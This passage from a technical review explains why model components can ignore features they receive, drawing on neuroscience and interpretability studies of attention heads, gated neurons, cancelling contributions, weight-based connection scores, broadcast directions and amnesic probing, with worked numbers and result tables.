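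The doctoral thesis *Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018), which contains the same work, describes the experiment. The team recorded 88 to 159 neurons in V1 and 24 to 37 in V2 simultaneously in three anaesthetised macaques. A screen showed moving gratings in eight orientations, 400 times each. The researchers counted each neuron's spikes in 100-millisecond windows and subtracted its average response to the grating. This left the variation from one trial to the next, so two neurons could not appear related merely because both responded to the stimulus. Five recording sessions with eight orientations each gave 40 data sets.

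For comparison, the team set aside some of the V1 neurons as a second target and matched them to the V2 neurons in number and firing rate. The average correlation between two neurons was 0.07, whether both were in V1 or one was in V1 and the other in V2. Weaker correlation between the areas therefore cannot explain why V2 followed fewer of V1's patterns.

They counted the patterns with reduced-rank regression, which *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes as the most popular method for this purpose. Ordinary linear regression predicts the target's activity as

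Y = XB,

where X is the activity of the source neurons and B is a matrix of coefficients. Reduced-rank regression restricts B to rank m, so the prediction depends on only m combinations of source neurons. Researchers increase m until the prediction stops improving. Source activity at right angles to those m combinations can change freely without affecting the prediction. V2 needed fewer combinations than the matched V1 neurons did. A circuit model in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* reproduces this difference with 30 neurons in each population.

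The recordings show that the two areas vary together, but not that V1 causes the changes in V2. Semedo found that V1 tended to lead V2 early in each presentation and V2 tended to lead V1 later, so influence probably runs both ways. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, tested causation in mice by briefly silencing V1 or a higher visual area called LM while recording from the other. Each area affected the other, but the set of neurons that responded changed within a hundred milliseconds. Fixed right angles between a source and its reader cannot explain changes this fast. A trained transformer's learned weights are also fixed, so if a component reads a feature only in some contexts, the cause must be the model's attention weights, which vary with the input, or its nonlinear functions.

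### Attention heads that look elsewhere or copy something else

An attention head can miss a feature because it gives almost no weight to the position that holds it. The head's output at position i is

sum over j of A(i, j) M h(j),

where A(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, h(j) is the stream at position j, and the matrix M combines the head's value and output maps. If an experimenter adds δ to the stream at position j and holds the attention weights fixed, the output changes by A(i, j) M δ. Suppose Mδ has a length of 4. With an attention weight of 0.01 the output moves by 0.04, and with a weight of 0.8 it moves by 3.2. Forcing the head to attend to the position would therefore reveal a response that was almost invisible before.

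A head can also attend to the position but copy something else from it. In this case, δ is at right angles to every row of the head's value map M, so Mδ is zero. The feature then won't appear in what the head copies, however large the attention weight is.

The feature may still change where the head attends, as information about the preceding token does in the induction head. A head ignores a feature completely only if the feature does not affect its queries, keys or values at the positions that matter.

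The keys may also respond weakly when the head already attends elsewhere. For a small change in the score for one position, the softmax function changes that position's attention weight by

A(1 − A) × (change in score).

A small change in an attention score changes the attention weight by 0.25 times as much when the weight is 0.5, but only about 0.01 times as much when the weight is 0.01 or 0.99. Raising the score by 5, however, increases a weight of 0.01 to about 0.6, so a head that ignores ordinary variation in a feature may respond to it when an experimenter adds a large amount.

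If Claude's continuation stayed in Spanish because the heads attended to tokens outside the question, swapping the languages at the passage tokens as well should change the continuation's language. If the heads attended to the question tokens but copied other information from them, swapping the languages in both places might still have no effect.

### Neurons that need a second feature

A neuron can have weights along a feature's direction and still not respond to it until another feature is present. Take a neuron with the output

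max(0, a + b − 1.5),

where a is the strength of a concept and b is the strength of a context. The function max(0, x) returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise.

| Context b | Concept a | a + b − 1.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Without the context, moving the concept from 0 to 1 doesn't change the neuron's output, because the sum stays below zero. With the context, the same move raises the output from 0 to 0.5. The neuron's weights are the same in both cases, but its readout vector is zero while the sum is negative and equals the input weights once the sum is positive. A gradient measured without the context would suggest that the neuron cannot read the concept.

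The last row shows how large interventions can mislead. Forcing the concept to 3 produces an output of 1.5 even without the context. The output stays flat up to a = 1.5 and then rises, so if the concept never goes above 1 in ordinary text, it normally has no effect on the neuron without the context, but a strong enough intervention will still produce a response. If a component's weights were at right angles to the concept, its output would stay flat at every value of a.

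Many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use another kind of gate. Each neuron in their MLP layers computes two dot products, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. In a simplified version, the output is a × max(0, b), where a and b are the two dot products. The output equals a when b = 1, but it is zero when b = 0, however large a is. If a feature affects only a, strengthening the feature cannot open the gate, so an output that stays the same at every strength does not prove that the neuron's weights are at right angles to the feature. The experimenter also has to vary the context, which can change b.

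Neuroscientists call this kind of multiplication a change of gain, and it is the main alternative to the null-space account of motor preparation. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) recorded from a region of the frontal cortex that helps monkeys follow moving objects with their eyes. As the animals prepared, activity in this region rose together with a measure of how strongly their eye movements responded to visual motion. Darlington and Lisberger propose that the region sets the strength of this response, so its activity can rise without moving the eyes when there is no visual motion to amplify.

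They also found that changes in firing during preparation predicted the movement that followed, which they take as evidence against the null-space hypothesis. They studied eye movements in one brain region, while Kaufman and colleagues studied reaching, so both accounts may be right about different parts of the brain.

The two mechanisms can also work together. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* describes a model of the rat's auditory and prefrontal cortex in which the two areas communicate through a few shared dimensions and contextual signals change the gain in the auditory area. The researchers built these connections by hand, so the model shows that this arrangement can work, but not that training would produce it.

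Gating would explain how a component can read a concept in one task and ignore it in another. An experimenter could test for gating by recording the same neuron in both tasks while changing only the concept.

### Readers whose contributions cancel

Suppose a feature raises an output by 0.9 through one component and lowers it by 0.8 through another. The net effect is 0.1, so the model seems almost to ignore the feature. Weakening the opposing component by 10 per cent changes its contribution to −0.72, and the net effect rises to 0.18. Cancellation is the only mechanism described here in which weakening a component that reads the feature can increase the feature's effect.

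Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, tested this prediction in language models and image classifiers. The work is a preprint by a single author and most of its effects are small, but its main tests used examples that had played no part in choosing the components. It starts from the formula for small changes introduced earlier and splits the result into contributions:

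net effect = ℓ · δ = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ.

Here δ is the change that an edit makes to the activations, ℓ is the readout vector of the chosen output, and each t is the contribution of one group of units or one path through the network. Shu measures how far the contributions cancel with the ratio

R = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)² / (t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ²).

Complete cancellation gives 0, and random signs give 1 on average. Contributions of +0.9 and −0.8 give 0.01/1.45, or about 0.007.

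In the formula, ℓ · δ is close to zero both when contributions cancel and when the weights are at right angles to the change. In the two-neuron muscle example, the contributions of +4 and −4 cancel inside a single reader, so its weights are at right angles to the change. When the canceling contributions come from separate components, each component reads the feature, and disturbing just one can restore the feature's effect on the output.

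The way an experimenter groups the contributions affects whether they appear to cancel. In one test, Shu edited the backgrounds of photographs and measured the effect on an image classifier trained on cat and dog breeds. Shu used the signs of the weights to divide the 512 units in the classifier's last layer into those that supported the predicted class and those that opposed it. Across 444 photographs, the average R for these two groups was 0.906, which indicates mild cancellation, and R was below 1 in 266 of the photographs. For foreground edits, the average was 1.089. When Shu counted all 512 units separately, the average for the same background edits was 9.263, because the units within each group mostly reinforced each other.

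To test cancellation, Shu edited a model's activations by adding a vector, then reduced the response of selected attention heads to that edit by 10 per cent, leaving their response to the original input unchanged. In two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, Shu used 16 pairs of names to choose two heads that opposed the edit's effect, and tested them on 256 other pairs. Weakening these heads strengthened the effect by 0.036 thousandths of a logit in Qwen and 0.153 thousandths in Llama. (A logit is a model's raw score for an answer before softmax turns it into a probability.) Weakening two heads that supported the effect reduced it by 0.132 thousandths of a logit in Qwen and 0.179 thousandths in Llama. When Shu changed words in the prompt instead of adding a vector, weakening the heads shifted the effect in the same directions, but by hundreds of times more.

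Units that oppose an effect may also be scattered through a layer. Shu studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them like tokens, and first tested blocks of 384 neighbouring MLP units. In one layer, weakening the block that seemed most likely to oppose the edit had no clear effect. Shu then selected 384 units from across the same layer by their effect, and weakening these increased the edit's influence by 0.0003086 logits. A researcher who tests only whole layers or blocks of neighbouring units could therefore miss the cancellation.

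A group of units can support a feature's effect on one output and oppose its effect on another. Shu chose two groups of 384 units in a later layer of the vision transformer and measured two class margins, each the difference between the scores of two bird species. Group A opposed the effect of background edits on the margin between American coot and brambling, and group B opposed their effect on the margin between black swan and ruffed grouse. Keeping the same units, Shu then weakened each group on 264 new images. The entries below give the average change in the size of the background's effect, in hundred-thousandths of a logit.

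| Group weakened | Coot and brambling | Swan and grouse |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Group B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

For group A, the difference between the two margins is 19.25 − (−10.90) = 30.15. For group B, it is 40.50 − (−7.64) = 48.14. Their sum, the interaction, is 78.29, which Shu reports as 78.30 because the entries are rounded. The interaction would be zero if each group affected both margins equally.

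Both margins come from the same forward pass, so the units had identical activations for each and only the readout differed. Describing group A as "the units that suppress the background" therefore makes sense only if the output is specified. The result is less surprising given that the two margins are different combinations of the model's scores and Shu selected each group for one of them. It also holds mainly as an average. Group A matched both signs in the table in 97 of the 264 images, and group B did so in 115. The effects are small, partly because Shu weakened each group by only 10 per cent. The largest entry in the table changes the odds between the two species by about 0.04 per cent.

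Adding the same vector to a language model's activations can have opposite average effects under different forms of prompt. Shu gave Qwen prompts in two forms, Direct and Alias, that linked two names to different attributes and asked about one of the names. In both forms, Shu added the same vector, which represented the relation between the names, at the same layer and measured its effect on the choice between "red" and "blue". Shu reversed the sign of the effect according to which name the question was about, so that effects on opposite answers could be averaged. Across 52 pairs of names, the average effect was +6.540 thousandths of a logit with Direct prompts and −1.756 thousandths with Alias prompts. With "orange" and "purple" as the answers, the averages were +6.263 and −3.513 thousandths, respectively.

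The model could still do the task when the sign changed. Its accuracy on red and blue was 81.7 per cent with Alias prompts, slightly higher than with Direct prompts. But the two kinds of prompt differ in wording, length and the position of the question, and Shu does not claim to know which of these caused the reversal. Llama's average effect did not reverse. With orange and purple, it fell from +2.321 with Direct prompts to +0.117 with Alias prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero.

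A feature whose effect can be positive in one prompt and negative in another may have an effect near zero in a third, where the model would appear to ignore it. Llama's result of +0.117 could be such a case, but weaker responses in every component would produce the same number. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the contributions separately.

### One concept in several formats

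A component may ignore one representation of a concept because it reads another. If Claude used one direction to name a passage's language and another to continue the text in that language, swapping either direction would change only the task that depends on it.

The Claude line-length experiment showed something close to this. The model broke lines in the right place without number words in J-space, but used them to report the count. Semedo describes a parallel in the visual cortex. The recorded V1 neurons interact differently with V2 neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field than with those that respond to a different part. The same source can therefore hold different information for different components, although in this case the information may concern different places rather than one concept in two formats.

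Finding a concept in many parts of the activations does not establish that it has several formats. Shu divided the activations of Qwen and Llama into four non-overlapping blocks of coordinates and could recover a relation between two names from each block. In every block of both models, a direction fitted on one type of question perfectly separated the relevant cases on another type, for 256 new pairs of names.

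A single direction could produce this result. If a feature adds 2 units to each of four coordinates, it has only one direction, (1, 1, 1, 1), but a component could detect it from any one of the coordinates. A component with the weights (1, −1, 0, 0) would ignore it completely. Ablating that direction would remove the feature from all four coordinates, whereas ablating one of several separate formats would not.

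Changing the concept in the text itself is a useful check. If a component responds when a French passage replaces a Spanish one, but not when an experimenter swaps one pair of directions for the two languages, it may be using a different representation of the language, or it may be responding to individual French words. To distinguish these, the experimenter would need several texts that share a language but few words. If the component responds to neither change, the evidence that it ignores the concept is much stronger.

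### Features that arrive too late

A component can read only what earlier components have written, so a component in layer 15 cannot use a feature that first appears in layer 20, even if its weights are perfectly aligned with that feature.

The component would respond to the feature's direction if an experimenter added it to the residual stream before layer 15, but not if they added it later. This would show that the component can read the direction, but not that it does so in normal use, because the model may never represent the feature that early on its own. Recording where the feature first appears without any intervention would show whether it does.

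Shu's vision transformer contains an extreme case, because its classifier reads only a single summary position after the last layer and ignores the image patches. When Shu edited the patches at that stage, the class margins changed by exactly zero for all 1,024 images tested. No later component reads the patch positions, so there are no contributions to cancel, and no edit there could have an effect, whatever its direction or size.

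Looped transformers are less restricted, because the first layer can use the last layer's output from the previous pass. Ordinary language models can do something similar by writing an intermediate result as text, which then passes through every layer as part of the input for the next token.

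## Is a feature read by many components or by few?

The mechanisms described so far explain how one component can ignore a feature it receives. The selective-reading hypothesis concerns the whole model. It predicts that only some of the components that receive a feature respond to it, whereas broadcast predicts that most do. To decide between these accounts, researchers have to count the components that read a feature. Some compare the weights of components, which shows what each component could read. Others change activations in a running model and record the effect.

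### Scoring connections from the weights

Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for pairs of attention heads in 2021, the composition score. Wang extends it to every kind of component under the name coupling coefficient. If the matrix W holds a writer's output weights and the matrix R holds a reader's input weights, the product RW describes what the reader can receive from the writer. The score compares the size of this product with the sizes of its two factors:

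C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1, and for two neurons it equals the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. A head has three scores as a reader, because an earlier head's output can enter its queries, its keys or its values.

In the earlier invented example, reader A gives the three coordinates of the stream weights of 2, 1 and 0. A writer that adds only to the first coordinate scores 0.89, one that adds only to the second scores 0.45, and one that adds only to the third scores 0. The squares of these scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which average one third. This is the chance level, 1/d for a stream of width d = 3, and it does not depend on the components' weights.

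A score of 0 means that nothing from the writer reaches the reader. A score of 1 requires the writer and reader to use the same single direction. Scores near chance are harder to interpret, because a reader that weights all three coordinates equally has C² = 1/3 for every writer, although it receives everything that any of them adds. The score therefore measures how strongly a reader's weights favour a particular writer, and it doesn't distinguish an indiscriminate reader from one with random weights.

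Heads tend to have low scores because they read many directions at once. If a head in GPT-2 small reads 64 directions equally and a neuron writes along one of them, the head receives the neuron's whole signal, but C is only 0.125. By chance, C is typically about 0.04.

### Narrow channels between particular heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, ran into this difficulty in GPT-2 small. They tested pairs of heads that earlier researchers had found to work together, and the composition scores of these pairs were not reliably higher than those of random pairs. The heads help the model continue a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A head in layer 3 detects that "John" occurs twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 use this information to make a head in layer 9 attend less to "John", and the layer-9 head copies the other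 name.

Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A head's C² is a weighted average of the C² of its parts, so many unrelated parts can hide one strong connection. For example, if all 64 parts have equal weight, and one scores 0.3 while the rest score at chance, the whole head scores about 0.05.

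Splitting the heads into parts showed that they connect through only a few of those parts. In one layer-8 head, one part's score for writing to the layer-9 head was five standard deviations above the average for the layer-8 head's parts. The layer-3 head wrote to the heads in layers 7 and 8 mainly through two of its parts. Merullo and colleagues also deleted the best-connected part of each of the four layer-7 and layer-8 heads, one at a time. This generally reduced the layer-9 head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 per cent, but it had little effect for one of the four heads.

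They also replaced a head's whole output with a vector along its strongest channel. Depending on how they scaled the vector, the layer-9 head avoided either the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of what the names were. The channel thus carries the name's position in the sentence and no information about the name itself.

These channels have only one or two dimensions in a stream of 768, but more than two heads can use the same channel. Four heads write the signal for avoiding a name, and Merullo and colleagues report that it made little difference which of the name-copying heads they chose as the reader. They found no such channel from the previous-token head to the induction head, which receives the signal through its keys. They therefore established narrow channels for some known connections in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m, but did not determine how common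 such channels are.

### A map of every pair

Wang scored all pairs of writers and readers in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs. Averaged over queries, keys and values, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs, depending on the model, have scores more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with about 5 per cent in untrained models.

| Where the earlier head's output enters | Pairs above chance | Pairs below chance |
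|---|---|---|
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |

In a pair of heads below chance, the directions that one head writes and the other reads are closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. Judging by the weights, then, an earlier head's output is more likely to influence where a later head attends than what the later head copies. The same difference between values and the other two channels appears in all seven models, and Wang doesn't know why.

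The percentages overstate how many specific connections exist. Trained components share some structure, so two heads can score above chance because both use a heavily used part of the stream. Wang therefore also compared each pair with other pairs of the same kind and the same distance apart in layers. By this standard, only 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small stood out. Most of them belong to a network of 133 heads, which have an average of 11 partners each. Many heads in the first two layers connect strongly to many later heads, while heads in the middle and late layers mostly receive connections.

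Some information does look like a broadcast. In GPT-2 small, the heads and neurons of every layer read the token embedding, the matrix that writes each token's identity into the stream, more strongly than expected by chance. Far fewer components read the position embedding. The heads in layers 1 and 2 read it, but the weights of almost all other heads are closer to perpendicular to it than expected by chance. This comparison is rougher than the one between heads because its baseline assumes that the stream uses all directions equally. Later heads may also read position information that the early heads have rewritten in another form.

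Direct connections between neurons are rarer still. Among 623 million pairs in GPT-2 small, Wang found 140,927 with an absolute cosine of at least 0.2. That is only about one pair in 4,400, but ten thousand times the roughly 14 expected by chance. The 2,066 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 also tended to be active together on ordinary text, with a median correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests that the model uses some of these connections, but two neurons can also be active together because they respond to the same thing.

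To test whether the map picks out components that work together, Wang divided the head network into communities using only its connections and ablated the one that contained the five known induction heads. Each test prompt was 128 random tokens followed by an exact repetition, and Wang measured how much better the model predicted the repetition than the first copy. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads in the community at their averages removed 94.7 per cent of this advantage. Freezing 30 random heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9 per cent, and freezing just the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent. The community therefore includes other heads that contribute to the copying.

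### Two directions with many users

The same map can show which directions are common to many components. Wang added up each direction's squared scores across all the attention matrices and the matrices that connect the model to its input and output. Wang then took the ten directions with the highest totals and kept the two most related to position and least related to token identity. Copying from earlier text depends on position because the model has to find what came after the previous occurrence of a token.

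Wang then deleted these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the final prediction. For comparison, Wang also deleted the two directions in which activations varied most on ordinary text. The table shows how much of the copying advantage disappeared. It also gives the rise in loss on ordinary text, measured in nats. (Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.)

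| Model | Two shared directions: copying removed | Rise in loss | Two most variable directions: copying removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

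Deleting two random directions removed at most 3 per cent of the copying advantage and hardly changed the loss. But the shared directions are important for much more than copying. A rise in loss of 1.3 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 3.7, and a rise of 9.7 nats divides it by about 16,000. After the deletion, the Pythia models could barely predict ordinary text, so they would be expected to stop copying too. The GPT-2 results are better evidence of a specialised channel, because deleting the shared directions reduced copying about as much as deleting the most variable ones, but did less than half as much damage to ordinary prediction. Wang left out a seventh model, GPT-Neo, in which deleting two random directions removed 60 to 98 per cent of copying.

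The width of a channel therefore does not determine how many components read it. These two directions occupy a tiny part of the stream, but Wang selected them because many components' weights use them. Deleting them removes them from the input of every later component at once, so the experiment cannot show how many of those components are needed for the copying.

### Directions that the weights amplify

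*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers the strongest structural evidence for broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude's weights amplify J-lens vectors, the directions that on average make the model more likely to say a given word, more than random directions. They passed vectors of length one through the next MLP layer and calculated the gain, which is the length of the output divided by the median output length for random directions.

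J-lens vectors had a gain near 1 in the early layers. Their gain rose to about 10 in the workspace layers and fell again near the output. The directions that individual MLP neurons write had a gain near 1 throughout. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express activations as a sum of a few learned features. The features most closely aligned with J-space had the highest gain, while the gain of the least aligned half stayed near 1.

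Gain is an imperfect measure of broadcast because it measures the total size of the response. A thousand neurons that each respond a little can produce the same gain as a few that respond strongly. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues separately analyzed the weights and found that directions aligned with J-space connect to more neurons than other directions do, and connect more strongly. They tested the gain of each vector on its own, and note that gain may depend on what else is in the activations.

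Some of the amplification may follow from how the vectors are defined. A J-lens vector is an average gradient of the model's output, so it tends to point in directions that later layers, including the next MLP layer, are sensitive to. The sparse autoencoder did not learn its features from these gradients, so that comparison is more independent, but the researchers still used the J-lens to sort the features into groups.

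Information also has to move between positions, and the study found a small group of attention heads that are especially good at moving J-lens vectors. The researchers scored each head on how strongly it amplifies these vectors and on whether it copies each one faithfully. A faithful copy of the vector for "lightning" is closer to "lightning" than to other words. The top 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers scored higher on both measures than the best heads for any comparison set. One set was the same J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves the angles between them.

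Removing these heads cut the model's rate of correctly reporting injected concepts from 0.54 to 0.09. It also changed the contents of J-space during ordinary reading. In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the 25 highest-ranked words at a position remained among the top 25, compared with 86 per cent after removing random heads. But the model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

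J-space content can therefore be available to many components while only a few heads relay it from one position to another. An experimenter would find few readers when counting across positions, but many when counting MLP neurons at a single position. The small effect on the next token also shows that much of the relayed content does not affect the immediate prediction, at least while the other heads still work.

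### Counting readers in a running model

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, counted the components that read a feature by changing activations. They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and their most detailed results come from Qwen3-4B. Each prompt contained up to twelve example sentences, each followed by a label, often an invented one such as "foo" or "bar". The model then had to label a new sentence, and it could work out which label went with which kind of sentence only from the examples.

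By the end of the prompt, the stream at each label token holds two features, the label itself and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class there. About ninety heads in the upper layers then attend from the end of the prompt to the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy those labels forward.

Gao and Gao used patching to separate the uses of the two features. When they exchanged the labels throughout a prompt, 86 per cent of the effect on the answer passed through the values that the upper layers read at the label tokens. When they instead replaced an example sentence with one of the other class, most of the effect passed through the keys, and patching the values of the eight most sharply focused readers moved the answer slightly in the wrong direction. The same heads thus use one feature to determine where they attend and the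 other to determine what they copy, although both are in the same vector.

The number of readers also differs between the features. In Qwen, where groups of four heads share keys and values, 3 of the 72 groups in the relevant layers carry about half the effect of exchanging the labels. By contrast, none of the twenty heads carries more than 5 per cent of the effect for writing the class.

A few heads write the new sentence's class, and many components read it. Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, produce 40 per cent of the effect of replacing the new sentence with one of the other class. When the researchers patched these two heads' outputs but held the attention queries of all later layers at their original values, 93 per cent of the effect disappeared, so nearly all of it passes through those queries. In SmolLM3-3B, another of the three models, more heads write the class.

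To measure what the readers contribute together, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of 20 of them with their averages. The model's preference for the correct label fell by 0.74 nats, roughly halving the odds in its favour. Replacing 20 random heads in the same layers had almost no effect, and no single reader accounted for more than 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao also found 24 heads that write against the most recent label. Removing these raised the preference by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but the model then favoured whichever label came last.

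Gao and Gao argue that the model needs so many readers because each has a limited effect on the output. A single reader's attention already distinguishes the two classes, if weakly, so the heads do not lack information. But no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a preference of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. This explains why there are several readers but not why there are ninety. There was also only weak support for the prediction that removing the seven heads with the largest direct effects would lower the preference by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The preference fell by 0.16 nats, with a margin of error that included zero.

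The figure of ninety depends on the definition, because Gao and Gao classified heads as readers by where they attended. Attention can be a poor guide to importance, as *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Gandikota and colleagues asked the model for the letter inside a particular shape and searched for the heads that retrieve it from the image. Two of the same researchers had selected such heads by attention in an earlier study. Patching the queries of the top 100 heads from that study redirected the answer to another part of the image in 64.2 per cent of cases. With the 32 heads that Gandikota and colleagues selected by patching, the figure was 74.0 per cent.

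The same study shows that the heads sufficient for a task may not be necessary for it. When all the other heads at the answer position lost access to the image, these 32 heads still produced the right letter in 95.1 per cent of cases, as long as the token that named the shape could still read the image. When only the 32 heads lost access, the answer was still right in 88.2 per cent of cases, because tokens between the shape's name and the answer had also read the letter. Accuracy fell to 2.6 per cent only when the researchers blocked both routes. A test of necessity might therefore count almost none of the 32 heads that a test of sufficiency would count as readers.

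### Separate heads for concept and language

Gandikota and colleagues also found two groups of heads that deal with different features of the same answer. They showed the model coloured shapes and asked, in English, German, French or Chinese, which shape had a certain colour. In each test, they patched head outputs from a run with a different image and language into the current run.

| Heads patched | Answer names the other image's shape | Answer changes language |
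|---|---|---|
| 32 heads that read the image | 82.0% | Never |
| 16 language heads | Never | 95.3% |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two groups occupy nearly the same layers, and the last MLP layers combine their outputs into a word. When a model answers "cercle", the concept of a circle therefore comes from one group of heads and the choice of French from the other. The language heads make up about 1.4 per cent of the model's 1,152 heads. In another test, which used photographs, Gandikota and colleagues set the language heads' outputs to their averages for English, and 96.5 per cent of the answers that would have been in another language came out in English.

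This division is much clearer than anything in the Claude language experiment, which did not identify the components behind the Spanish continuation. Still, patching a head's output shows only what the head passes on, and a head might receive information about the language without passing it on. For a given image, the image-reading heads pass on nearly the same information in every language. The words their outputs favoured had a cosine similarity of 0.95 when only the language changed and 0.50 when only the image changed.

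One reason may be that the image comes before the question in the prompt, as it must for the question's tokens to attend to it. The image positions therefore cannot contain the language of the question, and heads that copy from them have no language to copy. If so, the heads are selective because of the positions they copy from, and the experiment does not show whether they would copy the language if it were present there.

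### Permitted connections and actual use

The circuit for labelling sentences shows how much the connections that the weights permit can differ from those that carry a signal. In Qwen, sixteen early heads detect whether any label in the prompt has occurred twice. Other heads gather this information at the end of the prompt, where it lies along a single direction and affects the readers' queries. When no label is repeated, many readers attend mainly to the first token of the prompt and copy little from the labels.

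Gao and Gao compared this direction with the weights of 89 heads that read the labels. For each head, they calculated the direction that most changes the balance of its attention between the first token and the labels. The cosine between the two directions averaged only −0.03, compared with a typical magnitude of 0.015 for random directions, and was only about −0.1 even for the best-aligned heads. A map of connections might well have omitted these heads.

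However, the direction had a large effect on the running model. When Gao and Gao ran the model on prompts without repeated labels and added the direction at the strength that normally separates them from prompts with repeats, the ratio of attention on the first token to attention on a matching label fell by a factor of 6 to 38 in three readers. Weak alignment can have this effect because the signal is strong. The two kinds of prompt differ by about 39 units along the direction, which the coupling coefficient doesn't reflect because it divides out the size of everything it compares.

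High scores based on weights can also mislead, because low attention or a closed gate can keep a component from responding to a feature. The weights are the same in every context, so a count based on them alone cannot show whether the features a component reads depend on the task.

The same objection applies to the broadcast evidence from Claude. A gain of 10 for the "Spanish" vector means the next MLP layer can respond strongly to it, but the weights behind that gain are the same whether Claude is naming the language or continuing the passage. Attention and gating can still determine which components use a concept that many are able to read, so evidence for a broadcast format doesn't count against selective use.

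The behaviour of one label reader, a head in layer 29, fits the second of the two explanations for differences between tasks, that the same component responds to a feature in one context but not in another. The head put 21 per cent of its attention on the first token when labels repeated and 91 per cent when none did. The labels were in the prompt both times, with the same sentences before them, but the head copied almost nothing from them in the second case.

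The repeat signal does not affect all readers equally. When Gao and Gao removed the sixteen heads that detect repeated labels, the layer-29 head's attention partly returned to the first token, rising from 21 to 40 per cent. The attention of two other readers, in layers 22 and 24, did not return. The layer-22 head may come too early, since the heads that gather the signal are in layers 20 to 23. That does not explain the layer-24 head. Its weights may not pick up the signal, or it may respond to the part that remained, because removing the detectors eliminated only about half of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

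## Why can information be decoded without driving the output?

When none of the example labels repeated, the layer-29 head copied almost nothing from them, although a probe could still have decoded them from the residual stream. Such gaps arise because a probe is trained to predict one property from any useful information in the activations, while a component's weights are trained as part of a model that predicts text.

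A probe can even succeed without finding the property itself. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) points out that many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may only be recognising words.

### Erasing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a test that starts from a probe and checks whether the model uses the property the probe detects. The test erases that property from the activations and measures whether the model gets worse at its own task. They were responding to several warnings about probes, including a 2019 finding that a probe can score above chance on labels with no linguistic meaning.

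They applied it to BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, where the unmodified model predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. This figure is high because BERT could see the words it was predicting.

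| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (e.g. subject) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (e.g. person) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
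| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries easily, but erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, although six properties are too few to generalize from.

The top rows have a different problem. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly everything, and removing random dimensions was almost as harmful as removing the targeted ones. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for the first three properties. With the original erasure method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three. By Elazar and colleagues' standard, this is no evidence that the model uses those two properties.

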